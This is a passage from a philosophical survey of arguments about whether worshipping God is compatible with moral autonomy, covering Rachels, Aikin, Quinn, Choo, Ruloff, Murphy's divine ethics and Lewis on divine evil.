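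A worshipper must therefore put God's commands before everything else, and a moral agent must put her own judgment of what is right before everything else. Most people manage to be both parents and employees, because neither role always has to come first. Rachels thinks that the roles of worshipper and moral agent both do, so nobody can consistently hold both. His argument is as follows:

1. If any being is God, that being must be a fitting object of worship.
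2. No being could be a fitting object of worship, because nobody can worship and still be a morally autonomous agent.
3. Therefore, no being could be God.

The extract from the 1971 version reproduced in *There Cannot Be Any Being Who Is God* (2020) has the same three steps. The conclusion is that God *cannot* exist, so the first premise must be necessarily true. Rachels's view of "God" as a title is supposed to make it so, since a being that did not deserve worship could not hold the title. Quinn, who thought the argument unsound, mentioned it in *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy* (1975) alongside J. N. Findlay's earlier attempt to prove that there could be no God.

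Kazez objects that if morality is objective, there are things we have to do anyway, so a command not to kill hardly seems to threaten our autonomy. Rachels could agree, because a person who sees why killing is wrong can obey that command and still act on her own judgment. His complaint is that the worshipper agrees in advance to obey commands she has not yet heard.

Rachels admits that this idea of moral agency is controversial and that he has not fully defended it. Danaher, in a discussion of Scott Aikin's *The Problem of Worship*, sketches one possible defence. To be a rational agent is to act for a purpose, and perhaps nobody can do this without autonomy. But he gives no reason for the second claim. It needs one, because a soldier who always follows orders still seems to act for purposes, even if other people chose them.

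### Conscience, marriage and medals

Rachels considers four objections besides the reply that a perfectly good God would command only what is right. One is that God might command us only to follow our own consciences, so a worshipper could obey God and still direct her own life. Rachels answers that this would be a matter of luck, because the worshipper would still be committed to giving up her own judgment if God required it.

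Other philosophers have said that conscience is the voice of God, so anyone who follows her conscience is already obeying him. In the notes to his 1971 paper, Rachels refers to Geach, who held that when a person sees by reason that a practice is best never even considered, God has thereby made his law known to her, even if she is an atheist. Rachels replies that God would then be tricking us by controlling our thoughts while letting us think we governed ourselves. If God is telling us what is right, Rachels sees no reason why we could not find it out for ourselves, and if God is just giving arbitrary orders, Rachels considers conscience a sham.

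The charge of trickery is unfair to Geach. A music teacher who trains a pupil to hear wrong notes does not control what the pupil hears, and God might likewise have given us reason without controlling what we conclude. But this does not fully answer Rachels. If God also speaks to people in other ways, as most believers think he does, a worshipper has to decide what she would do if he told her to act against her conscience.

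Some theologians argue that sin has corrupted our consciences, so we should trust God instead. Rachels finds this inconsistent. To know that our judgment is corrupt, we would have to know of some duty we had missed, which we could not learn through corrupt judgment. And if God reveals the duty to us, we must still judge for ourselves that what he requires is right. The first point is too strong, since people often discover their own bad judgment, for example when they reread a letter they wrote in a rage the night before. The second point is better, but it shows only that we must use our own judgment once, in deciding to trust God, not that we must keep using it afterwards.

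The last objection is that a being might be worthy of worship even though nobody should worship it. Rachels imagines a Mrs Brown, who is worthy of a marriage proposal but is already married, and a Seaman Jones, who deserves a medal, though there may be reasons not to give him one. In the same way, perhaps God deserves worship, but we should love, respect and honour him without worshipping him, because worship would interfere with our lives as moral agents. Rachels replies that it would be fine to propose to Mrs Brown in other circumstances, but if his argument is right, there are no circumstances in which anyone should worship God. He concludes that nothing could be a fitting object of worship.

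This reply does not work for attitudes. A cruel joke may be funny even if it would never be right to laugh at it. If worship were mainly an attitude, like admiration, a being could similarly be worthy of worship even if it would never be right to worship it. But Rachels thinks that to worship is to accept a role. If nobody should ever be a slave, then nobody, however kind, is worthy of being a slave's master. So whether Rachels has a good answer to the objection depends on whether he is right about what worship is.

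### Aikin's definition

Scott Aikin's 2010 version builds obedience into a definition of worship. As Danaher's *Exegetical Note* (2011) sets it out, a rational moral agent worships a being when she does three things together:

1. She is unconditionally obedient to the being, and to whatever demands its existence and properties place on her.
2. She views it as absolutely worthy of worship.
3. She performs rituals or other communicative acts that express her obedience and her view of its worth.

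The second part uses the word "worship", so the definition would not help someone who didn't know what worship was. The first part matters most for Aikin's argument. He holds that unconditional submission to any authority violates the requirements of moral agency. He accepts conditional obedience, such as obeying the police while reserving the right to stop.

Aikin also argues that none of God's traditional attributes would make him worthy of worship. According to Danaher's discussion of *The Problem of Worship*, Aikin thinks that an all-knowing being would not respect our privacy, and that an omnipresent one would be harassing us by never leaving us alone. These arguments are not very convincing. An all-knowing being cannot help knowing what we think, so it is no more spying on us than a man who hears his neighbours through a thin wall is spying on them.

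Danaher points out that this survey is unnecessary if Aikin's definition is correct. If worship always includes unconditional obedience, and unconditional obedience is always wrong, then nobody should worship any being, whatever its attributes. He therefore rebuilds the argument by distinguishing conditional from unconditional worship. He argues that none of God's attributes makes even conditional worship reasonable, which leaves only unconditional worship, and moral agents must not engage in that. His conclusion no longer follows from a definition, but he now has to show that every proposed ground for worship fails, including Davison's modest claim that worship is a fitting response to excellence.

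Aikin and Robert Talisse later defended the argument together. In a passage quoted in *Worship is immoral*, they challenge believers to describe a kind of worship that differs from praise, thanks and admiration and does not involve submission. They think none exists. Bayne and Nagasawa's description of worship might meet this challenge, since it includes awe, love and a sense of the holy but does not mention obedience.

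### Three possible conclusions

In a commentary on Rachels, also called *God and Moral Autonomy* (2011), Danaher objects that Aikin tries to prove too much at once. Aikin wants to show that no rational agent should worship, that God is not worthy of worship, and that God does not exist. These conclusions need different premises, and someone who accepts one of them may have to reject another.

The conclusion that no rational agent should worship requires the fewest assumptions. It follows if worship involves a commitment to unconditional obedience, if that commitment is incompatible with moral agency, and if it is wrong to give up one's moral agency. None of these premises is about God, so they would apply equally to people who worshipped an emperor.

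To conclude that God exists but is not worthy of worship, we need to add that a being cannot be worthy of worship if nobody should ever worship it, which Rachels tried to show with Mrs Brown. We also need an independent reason to think that God exists, and we have to deny that he must be worthy of worship to be God. Oppy supports this denial in *Describing Gods*. If one god among many could be unworthy of worship, he sees little reason why the only god could not be. Ruloff (2025) defends the argument against Frederick Choo in *Moral Autonomy and Unconditional Submission to God*. He concludes that God is not worthy of worship but does not say whether God exists.

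The conclusion that there is no God also depends on two other premises. The first is that a being cannot be worthy of worship if nobody should ever worship it. The second, which Oppy denies, is that nothing could be God without being worthy of worship. Burling's theory of what "God" means would support the second premise, and the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, whom Oppy quotes, also thought that God would be a proper object of worship.

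Rachels's argument that there is no God proves less than an atheist might hope, even if it succeeds, because it does not rule out that an almighty, all-knowing and perfectly good being created the world. It implies only that this being could not hold the title of God. Rachels says that when we call a being God, we partly describe it and partly treat it as an object of worship, and his argument is about the second part.

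Both premises of Rachels's argument contain the word "worship", which must mean the same thing in each. Theists readily agree that God must be worthy of worship if it means hymns, prayers and reverence, but they may not if it means total subservience. Kazez, who is not a believer, says that if we had to define worship so extremely, a theist should simply deny that God must be worthy of it. So the more demanding Rachels and Aikin make their definition of worship, the more easily they can show that nothing deserves it, but the less reason a theist has to accept that God must deserve it.

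## Whether worship demands unconditional obedience

Rachels's argument depends on the claim that worshipping God commits a person to doing whatever he commands, even against her considered moral judgment. If she could worship God and still judge his commands for herself, she could be both a worshipper and a moral agent, and the argument would fail. Rachels finds support for the claim in the life of Abraham, whom Jews, Christians and Muslims honour as a model of faith.

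### Abraham's two stories

In Genesis 22, God tells Abraham to kill his son Isaac and burn him as an offering. Abraham does not argue. He builds an altar and ties Isaac up, and God stops him only when he reaches for the knife, saying that Abraham has shown that he fears God. Rachels argues that Abraham could have failed this test by disobeying, since the command went against both his wishes and his sense of what would otherwise have been right. Abraham passed because he put the command above both.

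Four chapters earlier, by contrast, Abraham challenges God's plan to destroy Sodom and Gomorrah for their wickedness. He objects that innocent people may die with the guilty, and asks, "Shall not the Judge of all the earth do right?" God agrees to spare the cities if they contain fifty righteous people. Abraham then bargains him down to forty-five, forty, thirty, twenty and finally ten.

Rachels thinks that even here Abraham knows he is doing something improper, because he calls himself dust and ashes and begs God not to be angry. Rachels also thinks nobody can judge, challenge, defy or disobey a being and still regard it as God. He quotes Albert Camus, who wrote that a man who submits God to moral judgment kills God in his own heart.

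But God does not seem to think Abraham has stopped treating him as God. He never rebukes Abraham, and he grants every request. Just before the bargaining starts, God decides to tell Abraham his plan, partly because Abraham will teach his descendants to act justly. Abraham's humble words may be simple courtesy, like a junior officer's "with respect, sir" before criticizing a general's plan.

Abraham judges God's plan for Sodom by a standard of justice that he expects God to share, and he challenges God to meet it. The story shows that a worshipper can judge and challenge God without defying or disobeying God. So the tradition that Rachels appeals to allows a worshipper to use her own moral judgment, at least until God gives her an order. The story does not show that she may disobey an order, because God has not ordered Abraham to do anything about Sodom, and an officer who argues against a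 plan may still carry it out if the general insists.

When God commanded Abraham to sacrifice Isaac, Abraham already had some evidence about who was speaking to him. The same voice had promised him a son when he was about a hundred years old and his wife about ninety, and the son had been born. Abraham may have obeyed because he trusted a speaker who had kept that promise, not because he would have obeyed any voice that claimed to be God.

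### Checking the commander

Many believers would reply to Rachels that a perfectly good God commands only what is right, so obeying him means doing only what we ought to do anyway. In *What if God commanded something terrible?*, Morriston (2009) includes this reply among three open to philosophers who base our duties on God's commands. They can say that God's goodness makes a terrible command impossible. They can change their theory so that we would have no duty to obey such a command, much as Adams did when he based duty on the commands of a *loving* God. Or they can accept that we would have to obey, because God is so far beyond us.

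Rachels answers the appeal to God's goodness by asking how we would know that a command came from God. A being must be perfectly good to hold the title "God". To find out whether a being is perfectly good, we have to find out, among other things, whether its commands are right. We therefore have to use our own moral judgment before we can recognize a being as God. Rachels says that if a command is wrong in our best judgment, we have good reason to withhold the title from whoever gave it.

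This answer helps the believer more than Rachels seems to notice. He is trying to show that a worshipper must give up her own judgment. But if nobody can recognise a being as God without judging its commands, and a wrong command is a reason to withdraw that recognition, then she needs her judgment for as long as she worships. Rachels might reply that she checks only once, at the start, and obeys from then on. In his notes, though, he says we could never be certain that a being was perfectly good, because we could not examine everything it did. If we had seen many good things and no evil ones, we would be justified in accepting that it was good, and later observations would confirm or disconfirm this. On that account, each new command is further evidence about the being's character.

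### Doubting the command instead of refusing it

Quinn based his reply to Rachels on a similar idea. Roberts, in *Essays in the Philosophy of Religion*, a review of Quinn's collected papers, explains that the reply depends on distinguishing two kinds of condition. A believer who says "I will obey God unless he orders something wrong" puts a *moral* condition on her obedience. A believer who says "I will do whatever God orders, but I must first decide whether this order is really his" puts an *epistemic* condition, one about knowledge, on her belief that the order came from God.

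A bank clerk might likewise be willing to carry out every instruction a customer gives about his own money. If a caller claiming to be that customer asks her to send all of it abroad, and she refuses because she doubts he is the customer, she has not disobeyed anyone she had agreed to obey.

In the same way, a believer can conclude that a terrible command does not come from God if it conflicts with her firm moral judgment. In his notes, Quinn quotes Kant, who thought Abraham should have said that he was certain he ought not to kill his good son, but was not, and never would be, certain that the voice was God's, even if it sounded from the sky.

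Roberts reports that Quinn also left the believer a second option: she may decide that the command really is from God and that she was mistaken in thinking the act was wrong. If she changes her mind for reasons that she herself accepts, she is still acting autonomously. Similarly, pilots flying through thick cloud learn to believe their instruments when the plane feels level but is banking steeply. A pilot who does this is still using her own judgment, even though she is overruling a strong conviction.

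Aquinas gives the believer a third option. He thought the Israelites did not steal when they plundered the Egyptians at God's command, because the command had made the property theirs. The believer therefore doesn't have to revise the belief that theft is wrong. This is plausible for property, since an owner can make taking something permissible by giving it away. Aquinas extended the idea to killing, but it is much less plausible for a child's life.

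Quinn later became less sure. In a 1986 paper that Roberts also summarises, he argued that a person could be justified in believing that God had commanded one thing and that morality required the opposite, and that neither duty overrode the other. He added that he would always decide that the apparent command was not divine, but wondered whether this only showed that he was the product of an "incredulous culture".

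### Whether a conflict has to be impossible

In *Moral Autonomy and Divine Commands*, Coulter (1989) explains that Rachels's conclusion rules out any possible state of affairs containing both a being worthy of worship and morally autonomous human beings. A single possible case would refute it. According to Roberts, Quinn offers two: a God who gives no commands, and a God whose commands always agree with the conscience of an autonomous person.

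Rachels dismisses such harmony as luck, since God might have commanded something else. Theists also usually want the harmony to be guaranteed, since they think God could never have been unworthy of worship. Quinn replies that a morally perfect being could not command just anything. The worshipper has agreed to do whatever God commands, but there are some things God could never command.

Even if a good God would never give a terrible order, promising to obey any order he gave could still be wrong. Suppose a man tells his gentle wife that he would kill anyone she named. She will never name anyone, and perhaps it is not in her nature to, but we would still think badly of him for the promise. It would be different if he trusted her only because she was gentle, and would stop trusting her the moment she named a victim. Then he never really made the promise he seemed to make. Similarly, whether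 God could give a terrible order matters less than whether the worshipper's commitment depends on his goodness.

Coulter's own thesis also assumes that a theory that bases duty on God's commands can be true in some possible worlds and false in others. Coulter concedes that the thesis fails without this assumption, but sees no reason to reject it.

*Worship and Moral Autonomy (1988)* distinguishes Quinn's reply from an earlier one by the philosopher Robert Oakes. Oakes argued that a perfectly good being cannot command what is wrong. On this reading, Quinn made the much stronger claim that such a being cannot command what the recipient *has good reason to think* is wrong. But a good father might tell his daughter to reveal a friend's secret because he knows, and she does not, that the friend is in danger. He is still good, even though she has good reason to think she should keep the secret.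 To defend Quinn's claim, a theist would have to say that God, unlike the father, would always make sure that the person commanded could see why the command was right.

In a note, *Worship and Moral Autonomy* observes that Quinn seems to set no limit on which moral beliefs a divine command might overturn, but suggests that he might have made an exception for "hard core" beliefs, such as the belief that gratuitous cruelty is wrong. With that exception, his position is sensible. A believer denies that a command is God's if it conflicts with a hard-core belief, but may give up a more doubtful belief that conflicts with a command.

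### An illustration with numbers

An example with invented numbers can illustrate how much a terrible command should shake someone's confidence in the speaker. Suppose you are 99% sure that the being speaking to you is perfectly good, and the only other possibility is that it is an impostor. It then orders you to commit an atrocity. You think a perfectly good being would give such an order with probability 0.001, because it might have a reason you cannot see. An impostor would give one with probability 0.2.

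Suppose there are 100,000 people in your position. For 99,000 of them the speaker is good, and 99 of them hear the order. For the other 1,000 the speaker is an impostor, and 200 of them hear it. So 299 people hear the order, but only 99 hear it from a good being. Since you are one of the 299, your confidence that the speaker is good should fall from 99% to about 33%.

The probability that the being is good after the order is

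(0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2) ≈ 0.33.

One sentence from the being has undone most of the evidence in its favour, because an impostor is two hundred times as likely as God to say it. You reached this result by asking who was more likely to be speaking, without putting your own judgment above God's.

The result changes if someone starts with more confidence. A person who was 99.99% sure of the speaker before the order would still be about 98% sure after it. She might think she ought to obey, but the one-in-fifty chance that she was about to commit an atrocity for a fraud would be a strong reason to wait and ask questions first. But if she thinks a perfectly good being could *never* give such an order, her confidence falls to zero, unless she was absolutely certain of the speaker to begin with. Kant thought Abraham should have reasoned this way.

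We can also easily start out too confident that a being is good. Good behaviour is evidence of goodness only to the extent that an impostor would have behaved differently, and a patient impostor would behave the same way. A swindler who wants to borrow a fortune, for example, will first borrow small sums and repay them promptly. This is a problem for Rachels's claim that many good deeds and no evil ones would justify us in thinking a being good.

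The illustration also bears on the claim that our consciences are too corrupt to judge God's commands. A theologian could accept Rachels's point that trusting God takes at least one moral judgment of our own, but still say we should not be surprised when a good God orders something that looks terrible to us. Suppose this raises the probability that a good God would give the order from 0.001 to 0.05. You would then remain about 96% sure that the speaker was good. But you used the same conscience to decide that the being was good, and if it is corrupt, you should not have been 99% sure. If you had been only 60% sure, your confidence would fall to about 27%. The theologian therefore has to explain why we could trust our conscience to judge that the being is good but not to judge its commands.

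### What is left for obedience to do

If a believer never accepts a command as God's when it conflicts with her firm moral judgment, God's commands may seem to have no effect. She would resemble a man who promises to eat everything his wife cooks, then denies that she cooked any dish he dislikes. He would keep his promise to the letter, but his wife might doubt that it meant anything. Robson (1995), in *Divine command theory and the foundations of ethics*, quotes a similar objection from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre says that I ought to do what a divine being commands only if the command is right, but if I can judge that for myself, I don't need the divine being to instruct me.

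MacIntyre's objection is too quick, because people can recognise a right answer without being able to find it themselves. Many people who could never have solved a crossword clue can see that the answer is right when someone tells them. Our moral judgment is also weak on many questions. A believer may have no firm view about how much of her income to give away, and a command to give a tenth could settle the matter without overruling any of her convictions. Other commands concern things that were morally neutral before, such as which day to rest on.

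A person can have good reason to do everything God commands without having a duty to obey him. Pruss (2007) reports an argument of this kind from Mark Murphy. God would command only what we have reason to do, but it does not follow that his command is itself one of our reasons. A driver who stops at a red light because a child is crossing the road does what the law requires, but not because the law requires it. A believer might likewise follow God's commands because they are good advice.

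The strongest defenders of obedience reject this comparison with advice. In *Kantian Autonomy and Divine Commands*, Jeffrie Murphy (1987) argues that Rachels assumes what he needs to prove. Murphy says autonomy cannot just mean doing what one wants, or whatever one judges to be rational, however careless the judgment. On a more plausible account, an autonomous person decides what she ought to do from the best moral reasons available to her, and acts on that decision. People who base duty on God's commands think a command from God is the best moral reason there could be. If they are right, a person who obeys God for that reason is fully autonomous, so Rachels needs to show that they are wrong.

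Jeffrie Murphy compares Rachels's argument with the political philosopher Robert Paul Wolff's argument that no government could have legitimate authority over autonomous people. The comparison shows that Rachels's argument could also rule out human authority. As Coulter states it, the principle is that no autonomous person can have a duty to do something simply because God, or any other agent, has commanded it. That would seem to imply that a footballer has no duty to leave the pitch when the referee sends him off.

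Jeffrie Murphy claims only that obedience and autonomy can be consistent, and his reply shows this. But on the view he describes, an act is right only because God wills it. Someone who holds that view can hardly check whether God's commands are right, and again faces Leibniz's question of why anyone should praise God for being just. To keep both autonomy and praise, a believer needs some understanding of goodness that does not come from the commands. Robson tries to supply this by holding that God's commands bind us because of his nature, which is goodness itself. In *Kant on Recognizing Our Duties as God's Commands*, John Hare argues that even Kant allows what Hare calls autonomous submission. Kant objected to deriving morality from God's will but thought that we should recognise our duties as God's commands.

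### Deferring to a moral authority

Choo (2022) writes mainly about commands to worship in *Can a worship-worthy agent command others to worship it?*, but he also defends obedience itself against Rachels. He first borrows the philosopher C. Stephen Evans's suggestion that God could leave us plenty of room to think. Commands that covered every minute would undermine our autonomy, but a command to help the poor would leave us to work out when and how. In Eden, God likewise forbade Adam and Eve one tree and let them choose among the others.

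Choo recognises that this will not satisfy Rachels, because even a rare and general command might conflict with what someone believes is right. His main reply is that the conflict disappears once the worshipper hears the command. Many believers think that God is a moral authority who can create duties for us. Those who do not should at least accept that a being worthy of worship knows more about morality than we do and commands only what agrees with it. In either case, the worshipper will revise her moral belief and do what she now believes is right. We often defer to people who know more than we do, and nobody thinks this destroys our autonomy.

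Ruloff denies that deferring to God is like deferring to doctors and judges. He grants that it is sensible to take experts at their word, because they are more likely than we are to be right and nobody has time to look into everything. But he thinks we always do so conditionally. A patient whose doctor tells him to stop smoking can ask why, and the doctor can and should explain. A convicted man can ask the judge to justify the verdict and the sentence. On the account of worship that Rachels and Aikin share, however, God demands that worshippers set aside their own convictions and act automatically. If so, our deference to doctors and judges gives us no reason to think that unconditional deference to God is appropriate.

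Choo tried to answer this kind of objection in advance, saying that talk of conditional and unconditional obedience confuses matters. Worship may require unconditional obedience, but a person chooses to worship only if she judges the being worthy of it, and she need not keep obeying if she changes her mind. Ruloff finds this reply baffling. He agrees that worship is conditional in that sense, but says the relevant question is whether the worshipper can ask for reasons.

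Autonomy seems to depend more on being free to refuse than on being free to ask why, so Ruloff's sense of "conditional" is not the most important one. In his own examples, the patient can listen to his doctor's reasons and go on smoking, but the convicted man has to serve his sentence whether or not the reasons he is given satisfy him. Worshippers also seem able to ask God for reasons. Abraham asked about Sodom and got an answer. Job asked and got no explanation, but the Book of Job does not suggest that he had stopped worshipping. Ruloff rules out such questions by using Rachels's and Aikin's definition of worship, which a believer can reject. His criticism still works against Choo, who was willing to accept that definition.

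A different weakness of Choo's reply is that it describes only one of two ways a worshipper can respond to a command that seems wrong. She can revise her belief about the act, as he says, but his own condition also allows her to revise her belief that the being deserves worship. In the illustration above, the second response was more reasonable. If she would *never* choose it, whatever the command, then her judgment that the being is worthy no longer affects whether she obeys, and Rachels is right that she has stopped acting as a moral agent. If she sometimes would, her obedience is not unconditional in the sense that worried Rachels. Choo has defended a very strong form of trust, which can be reasonable.

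### Whether conditional worship is still worship

Someone may object that conditional trust, however strong, is not worship. Danaher describes a conditional form of worship on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), which differs from the unconditional form only in the kind of obedience. Aikin would not accept it as worship of God. Ruloff quotes him as saying that worship is "all in" and involves the greatest trust and the most complete dependence.

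This is partly right, since a bride who promised to stay with her husband subject to an annual review would not seem to understand marriage. But a commitment can depend on a condition without the person watching for its failure. A guest at a friend's table does not test the soup for poison, and it would be insulting if she did. She trusts him completely, but her trust depends on his being her friend, and she would stop eating if she saw him pour poison into her bowl.

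If worship is a response to a being's qualities, it has to depend on them. Someone who would worship her god whatever it turned out to be, even Leibniz's devil, is not honouring it for its goodness, since she would honour it just as much if it had none. She may be loyal, frightened or stubborn, but it is hard to see how, in worshipping, she recognises that the being deserves it. So anyone who thinks that only a good being merits worship has a reason to prefer worship that is conditional on the being's goodness.

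Obedience is also less central to worship than Rachels suggests. Choo describes a worshipper's state of mind in terms of gratitude, praise, awe, reverence, love and the belief that the being is as great as any being could be. He doesn't include obedience, and neither do Bayne and Nagasawa in their account. A person could have all these attitudes, and sing and kneel to express them, without agreeing in advance to obey an order to kill her son.

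Rachels's argument succeeds against people who promise to obey God whatever he commands, and some believers think faith requires this. They can point to Abraham, whom God praises for being willing to sacrifice his son. A believer who worships conditionally has to say either that Abraham had unusually good evidence that God was speaking and could be trusted, or that he should have refused, as Kant thought.

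## Whether a perfect being must be good to us to deserve worship

If a being must be good to deserve worship, it matters what its goodness includes. Mill insisted that "good" keep its human meaning, and he assumed that a good God would care how our lives go. Philosophers who base worship on perfection honour God for what he is in himself. These views conflict if a being could be supremely excellent without caring about our welfare.

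Mark Murphy, who explains God's holiness in terms of God's absolute perfection, argues in *God's Own Ethics* (2017) that this is possible. He uses "ethics" to mean what a being is disposed to treat as reasons for acting, and what types of reasons it treats them as. *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*, his later reply to a critic, defends the book's claim that a perfect being's ethics is not one of maximal love.

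### Reasons that permit and reasons that require

Murphy distinguishes requiring reasons from justifying reasons. If you ignore a requiring reason, you act irrationally unless you have a good enough reason on the other side. An approaching bus gives you a requiring reason to step back. A justifying reason makes an act sensible, but you need no excuse for ignoring it. The beauty of Venice is a justifying reason to go there, but someone who could easily go and never does has made no mistake.

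In her review *God's Own Ethics*, Ebels-Duggan (2019) explains how Murphy applies this to welfare. He thinks humans have requiring reasons to prevent harm to one another, so a good person who lets someone suffer must have a good reason for it. He denies that the same is necessarily true of an absolutely perfect being. Our welfare gives such a being justifying reasons to help us, but it could decline to help without a reason.

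Murphy starts from the point that when something is bad for you, it may not be obvious why anyone else should prevent it. Philosophers in the traditions of Hobbes, Hume, Aristotle and Kant have tried to explain why we should. Murphy argues that every plausible explanation relies on features of human beings that a perfect being might not share. For example, one explanation is that we should help other people because we may need their help some day, but a perfect being will never need ours.

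Murphy also argues from sovereignty, as Wilson explains in *Murphy's Anselmian theism and the problem of evil*. Murphy counts sovereignty among the perfections. He thinks the most sovereign being possible would be free to decide what sort of world there is, and would be the source even of creatures' value. Such a being would have less discretion if it had requiring reasons to create us or make us happy.

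A perfect being must not intend evil. To intend something is to make it part of what counts as success. A torturer intends pain, because he fails if his victim feels nothing. A dentist may cause pain without intending it, because the treatment can succeed painlessly. Murphy thinks that a being that made our suffering a condition of its own success would mar its agency, and that no good it could achieve this way would justify doing so. A perfect being therefore has decisive reasons not to intend harm to us, whether as an end or as a means, but it may allow harm that it does not intend.

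It is unclear whether sovereignty supports such a sharp contrast. If decisive reasons against intending evil do not make a being less sovereign, it is hard to see why requiring reasons to prevent evil would. Murphy could reply that a ban on intending evil leaves a perfect being free to make almost any world, while a requirement to look after us would rule out most of them. But he would still need to explain why the greater restriction is a defect. A judge is no worse for having to acquit every innocent defendant, even though she has less discretion than a judge who may decide as she pleases.

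If Murphy is right, the suffering in the world is no evidence against the existence of a perfect being, because we had no reason to expect such a being to prevent it. But this answer to the problem of evil might leave us with no reason to care about God.

### Worship and allegiance

Murphy answers this worry by distinguishing worship from allegiance, which is taking a being's side and adopting its purposes. People can give either without the other. An officer may revere the enemy's commander as the greatest general of the age and still do everything she can to defeat him. A voter may give lifelong allegiance to a party whose leaders she finds mediocre.

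Murphy says little about worship because he thinks a perfect being is worthy of it just by being perfect. McCoy (2019), in *Worship-Worthiness and Absolute Perfection*, quotes Murphy's condition that there must be "a massive inequality" of value between the being and the worshipper. The inequality must also be in a kind of value that we cannot disregard and that takes priority over other kinds, such as usefulness. Murphy says he worships Thomas Aquinas for his brilliance, but only in a colloquial sense. Neither condition refers to what the being does for us.

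Allegiance needs more, because it makes little sense to adopt the purposes of a being that gives no weight to anything we care about. Murphy holds that the being's ethics must be sufficiently like our own. Perfection alone does not guarantee this, but a perfect being could choose it. People can give themselves new reasons by making promises. A man who promises to drive his neighbour to hospital now has a requiring reason to do it, although he may have been free to refuse before he promised. Murphy thinks God can do the same, and that the Bible describes him doing so when he makes covenants with people.

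Ebels-Duggan reports that Murphy thinks we would have reason to ally ourselves with God, and to subordinate our wills to his, if two conditions held. The first is that God would never direct us to violate our ordinary obligations, including those concerning one another's welfare. The second is that we would achieve our reasonable aims better by following him than by acting on our own judgment or in some other way. God could promise both without promising to prevent every harm he can. Murphy supports this by imagining three political authorities that it would be sensible to accept even though they do not aim at their subjects' welfare as a good person would.

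A benefit can be a perfectly good reason for allegiance, even if the second condition can make Murphy's God seem to be offering a bribe, as Ebels-Duggan admits. Workers join a union partly because it will get them better pay, and nobody thinks they have joined for the wrong kind of reason. But if they said the union was admirable *because* it paid them, they would be making the same mistake as someone who admires the demon for its threats. So Murphy has a good reason to treat allegiance and worship as separate questions, since what we stand to gain bears directly on whether to take God's side but does not show that God merits worship.

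According to Wilson, Murphy thinks that a perfect being must be worthy of allegiance as well as worship to be God. A perfect being that had promised us nothing would therefore deserve our worship without being God.

Ward's account of biblical worship in *Good Enough to be God* (2022) makes this result hard to accept. He says the Bible tells people to orient their lives towards God in everything they do, for his own sake and whatever else happens. On this view, someone can worship God by making coffee for her husband. Ward denies that people must think the object of such devotion is massively greater than they are. For example, the groom in the 1662 *Book of Common Prayer* tells the bride, "with my body I thee worship", and the New Testament describes people whose god is their belly.

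Anyone who orients her whole life towards a being has surely taken its side. So if worship is the whole-life devotion that Ward says the Bible demands, a being must deserve allegiance to deserve worship, and on Murphy's own account perfection is not enough to deserve allegiance. Ward thinks that only a perfect being could deserve such devotion, but he also counts the rescue from Egypt as a reason God could justly demand it of the Israelites. He also allows that a wife may stop orienting her life around a husband who abuses her. It would be strange if devotion to God had to be unconditional but required no assurance about how he would treat us.

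### Whether indifference is compatible with perfection

Several critics have questioned whether a perfect being could lack requiring reasons to help us. In *Intrinsic value and love*, Wielenberg (2017) gives two arguments against Murphy, one from the intrinsic value of human beings and one from the intrinsic badness of their suffering. If agony is bad in itself, and not just bad for the person in it, then anyone who can prevent it, human or divine, seems to have a reason to do so.

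In reply to the argument from human value, Murphy says that creatures have value only through their relation to God, the source of all value. This does not obviously make their value weaker. Moonlight comes from the sun, but people can still find their way home by it. Murphy might answer that the moon does not light the sun, and that value we get from God cannot give us a claim on him. Even so, most parents think a child they freely chose to have has a claim on them.

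Wielenberg also imagines a perfect being that wants to put on a beautiful light display followed by a beautiful symphony. As Wilson describes the case, the being creates a few humans as a means to this, and they live short, excruciatingly painful lives. Their pain is an unintended side effect, so the being seems to do nothing that Murphy's theory forbids.

Murphy considers several answers in *Replies to Wielenberg, Irwin, and Draper* (2017). He suggests that a perfect being would create only for the sake of some creature, and nobody benefits from this performance. But he recognizes that the example could include an audience who enjoy the music without knowing that people suffer for it. He ultimately accepts that a perfect being with a good reason might be able to create such a world, and says that the people in pain would have no reason to give it their allegiance.

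This answer is consistent, but Murphy asks us to accept a great deal. The being in the story would still be perfect, so on his account it would still be worthy of worship, even by the people whose pain made the concert possible. In *Evil for Freedom's Sake?* (1993), the American philosopher David Lewis had described a similar figure as a hypothesis about the Christian God. He suggested that a God who could prevent evil and does not might be a kind of devil, such as "a fanatical artist" who cares only about the beauty of what he makes. Murphy would call such a being perfect. Lewis's view is tempting because we do not usually think that a magnificent aim excuses an artist who ignores the screams of his models.

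Wilson offers a way to avoid this result by asking what could move a perfect being to act. Murphy thinks that such a being is perfectly free, meaning that its only desires come from recognising reasons. Suppose that our welfare merely makes it *permissible* for the being to help us, as it is permissible to wave your arms in an empty office. Then nothing would ever move it to help, and if its other reasons were of the same type, it would have had no motive to create anything either. So its reasons to help us must count in favour of helping. And a perfectly free being, having no other desires, would be moved by such reasons in proportion to their strength and would act on them unless something outweighed them.

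If Wilson is right, a perfect being would be inclined to be good to us even if nothing required it to be. The suffering we see would then be evidence against its existence after all, though Wilson allows that such a being might have aesthetic or other reasons that we cannot weigh against our welfare. Murphy could avoid this conclusion by allowing that God has brute preferences, as a person may prefer blue to green for no reason. But he regards perfect freedom as an uncontroversial part of perfection, and a God who left children in pain because of a brute preference would seem less perfect.

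Ebels-Duggan objects instead that Murphy may be right about God but wrong about us. She doubts that human beings have to treat every harm to others as something to prevent. On a broadly Kantian view, we must respect other people and sometimes promote their happiness, but we have a lot of freedom over when and how. If this view is right, Murphy's God follows much the same rules as we do, so his goodness is not strange and he comes much closer to meeting Mill's standard.

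This makes Murphy's God more familiar, but perhaps only because we are thinking of human helpers. A doctor may take a holiday even though people will fall ill while she is away, because otherwise she would have no life of her own. An almighty being, however, gives up nothing by helping. Even a Kantian would probably blame someone who could save a drowning child by lifting a finger but didn't. Richard Swinburne has also argued that God must be under the same sort of moral requirements as we are. In *God Is Not Best-Acting*, Murphy is not persuaded, though he grants that Swinburne raises issues that deserve more work.

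### Lewis on divine evil

The dispute so far concerns a being that allows suffering. Lewis thought that philosophers had paid too little attention to suffering that God is supposed to inflict. Lewis, who Schmitt (2015), in *Le polythéiste le plus extrême*, says never hid his atheism, left an outline of the argument, and Philip Kitcher wrote it up after his death as *Divine Evil* (Lewis, 2007). It runs roughly as follows:

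1. According to a traditional Christian doctrine, God punishes some people with unimaginable agony that never ends.
2. Nothing a person could do in a finite life deserves this, so God would be doing evil in inflicting it.
3. People who worship God and believe the doctrine think that he is right to inflict it.
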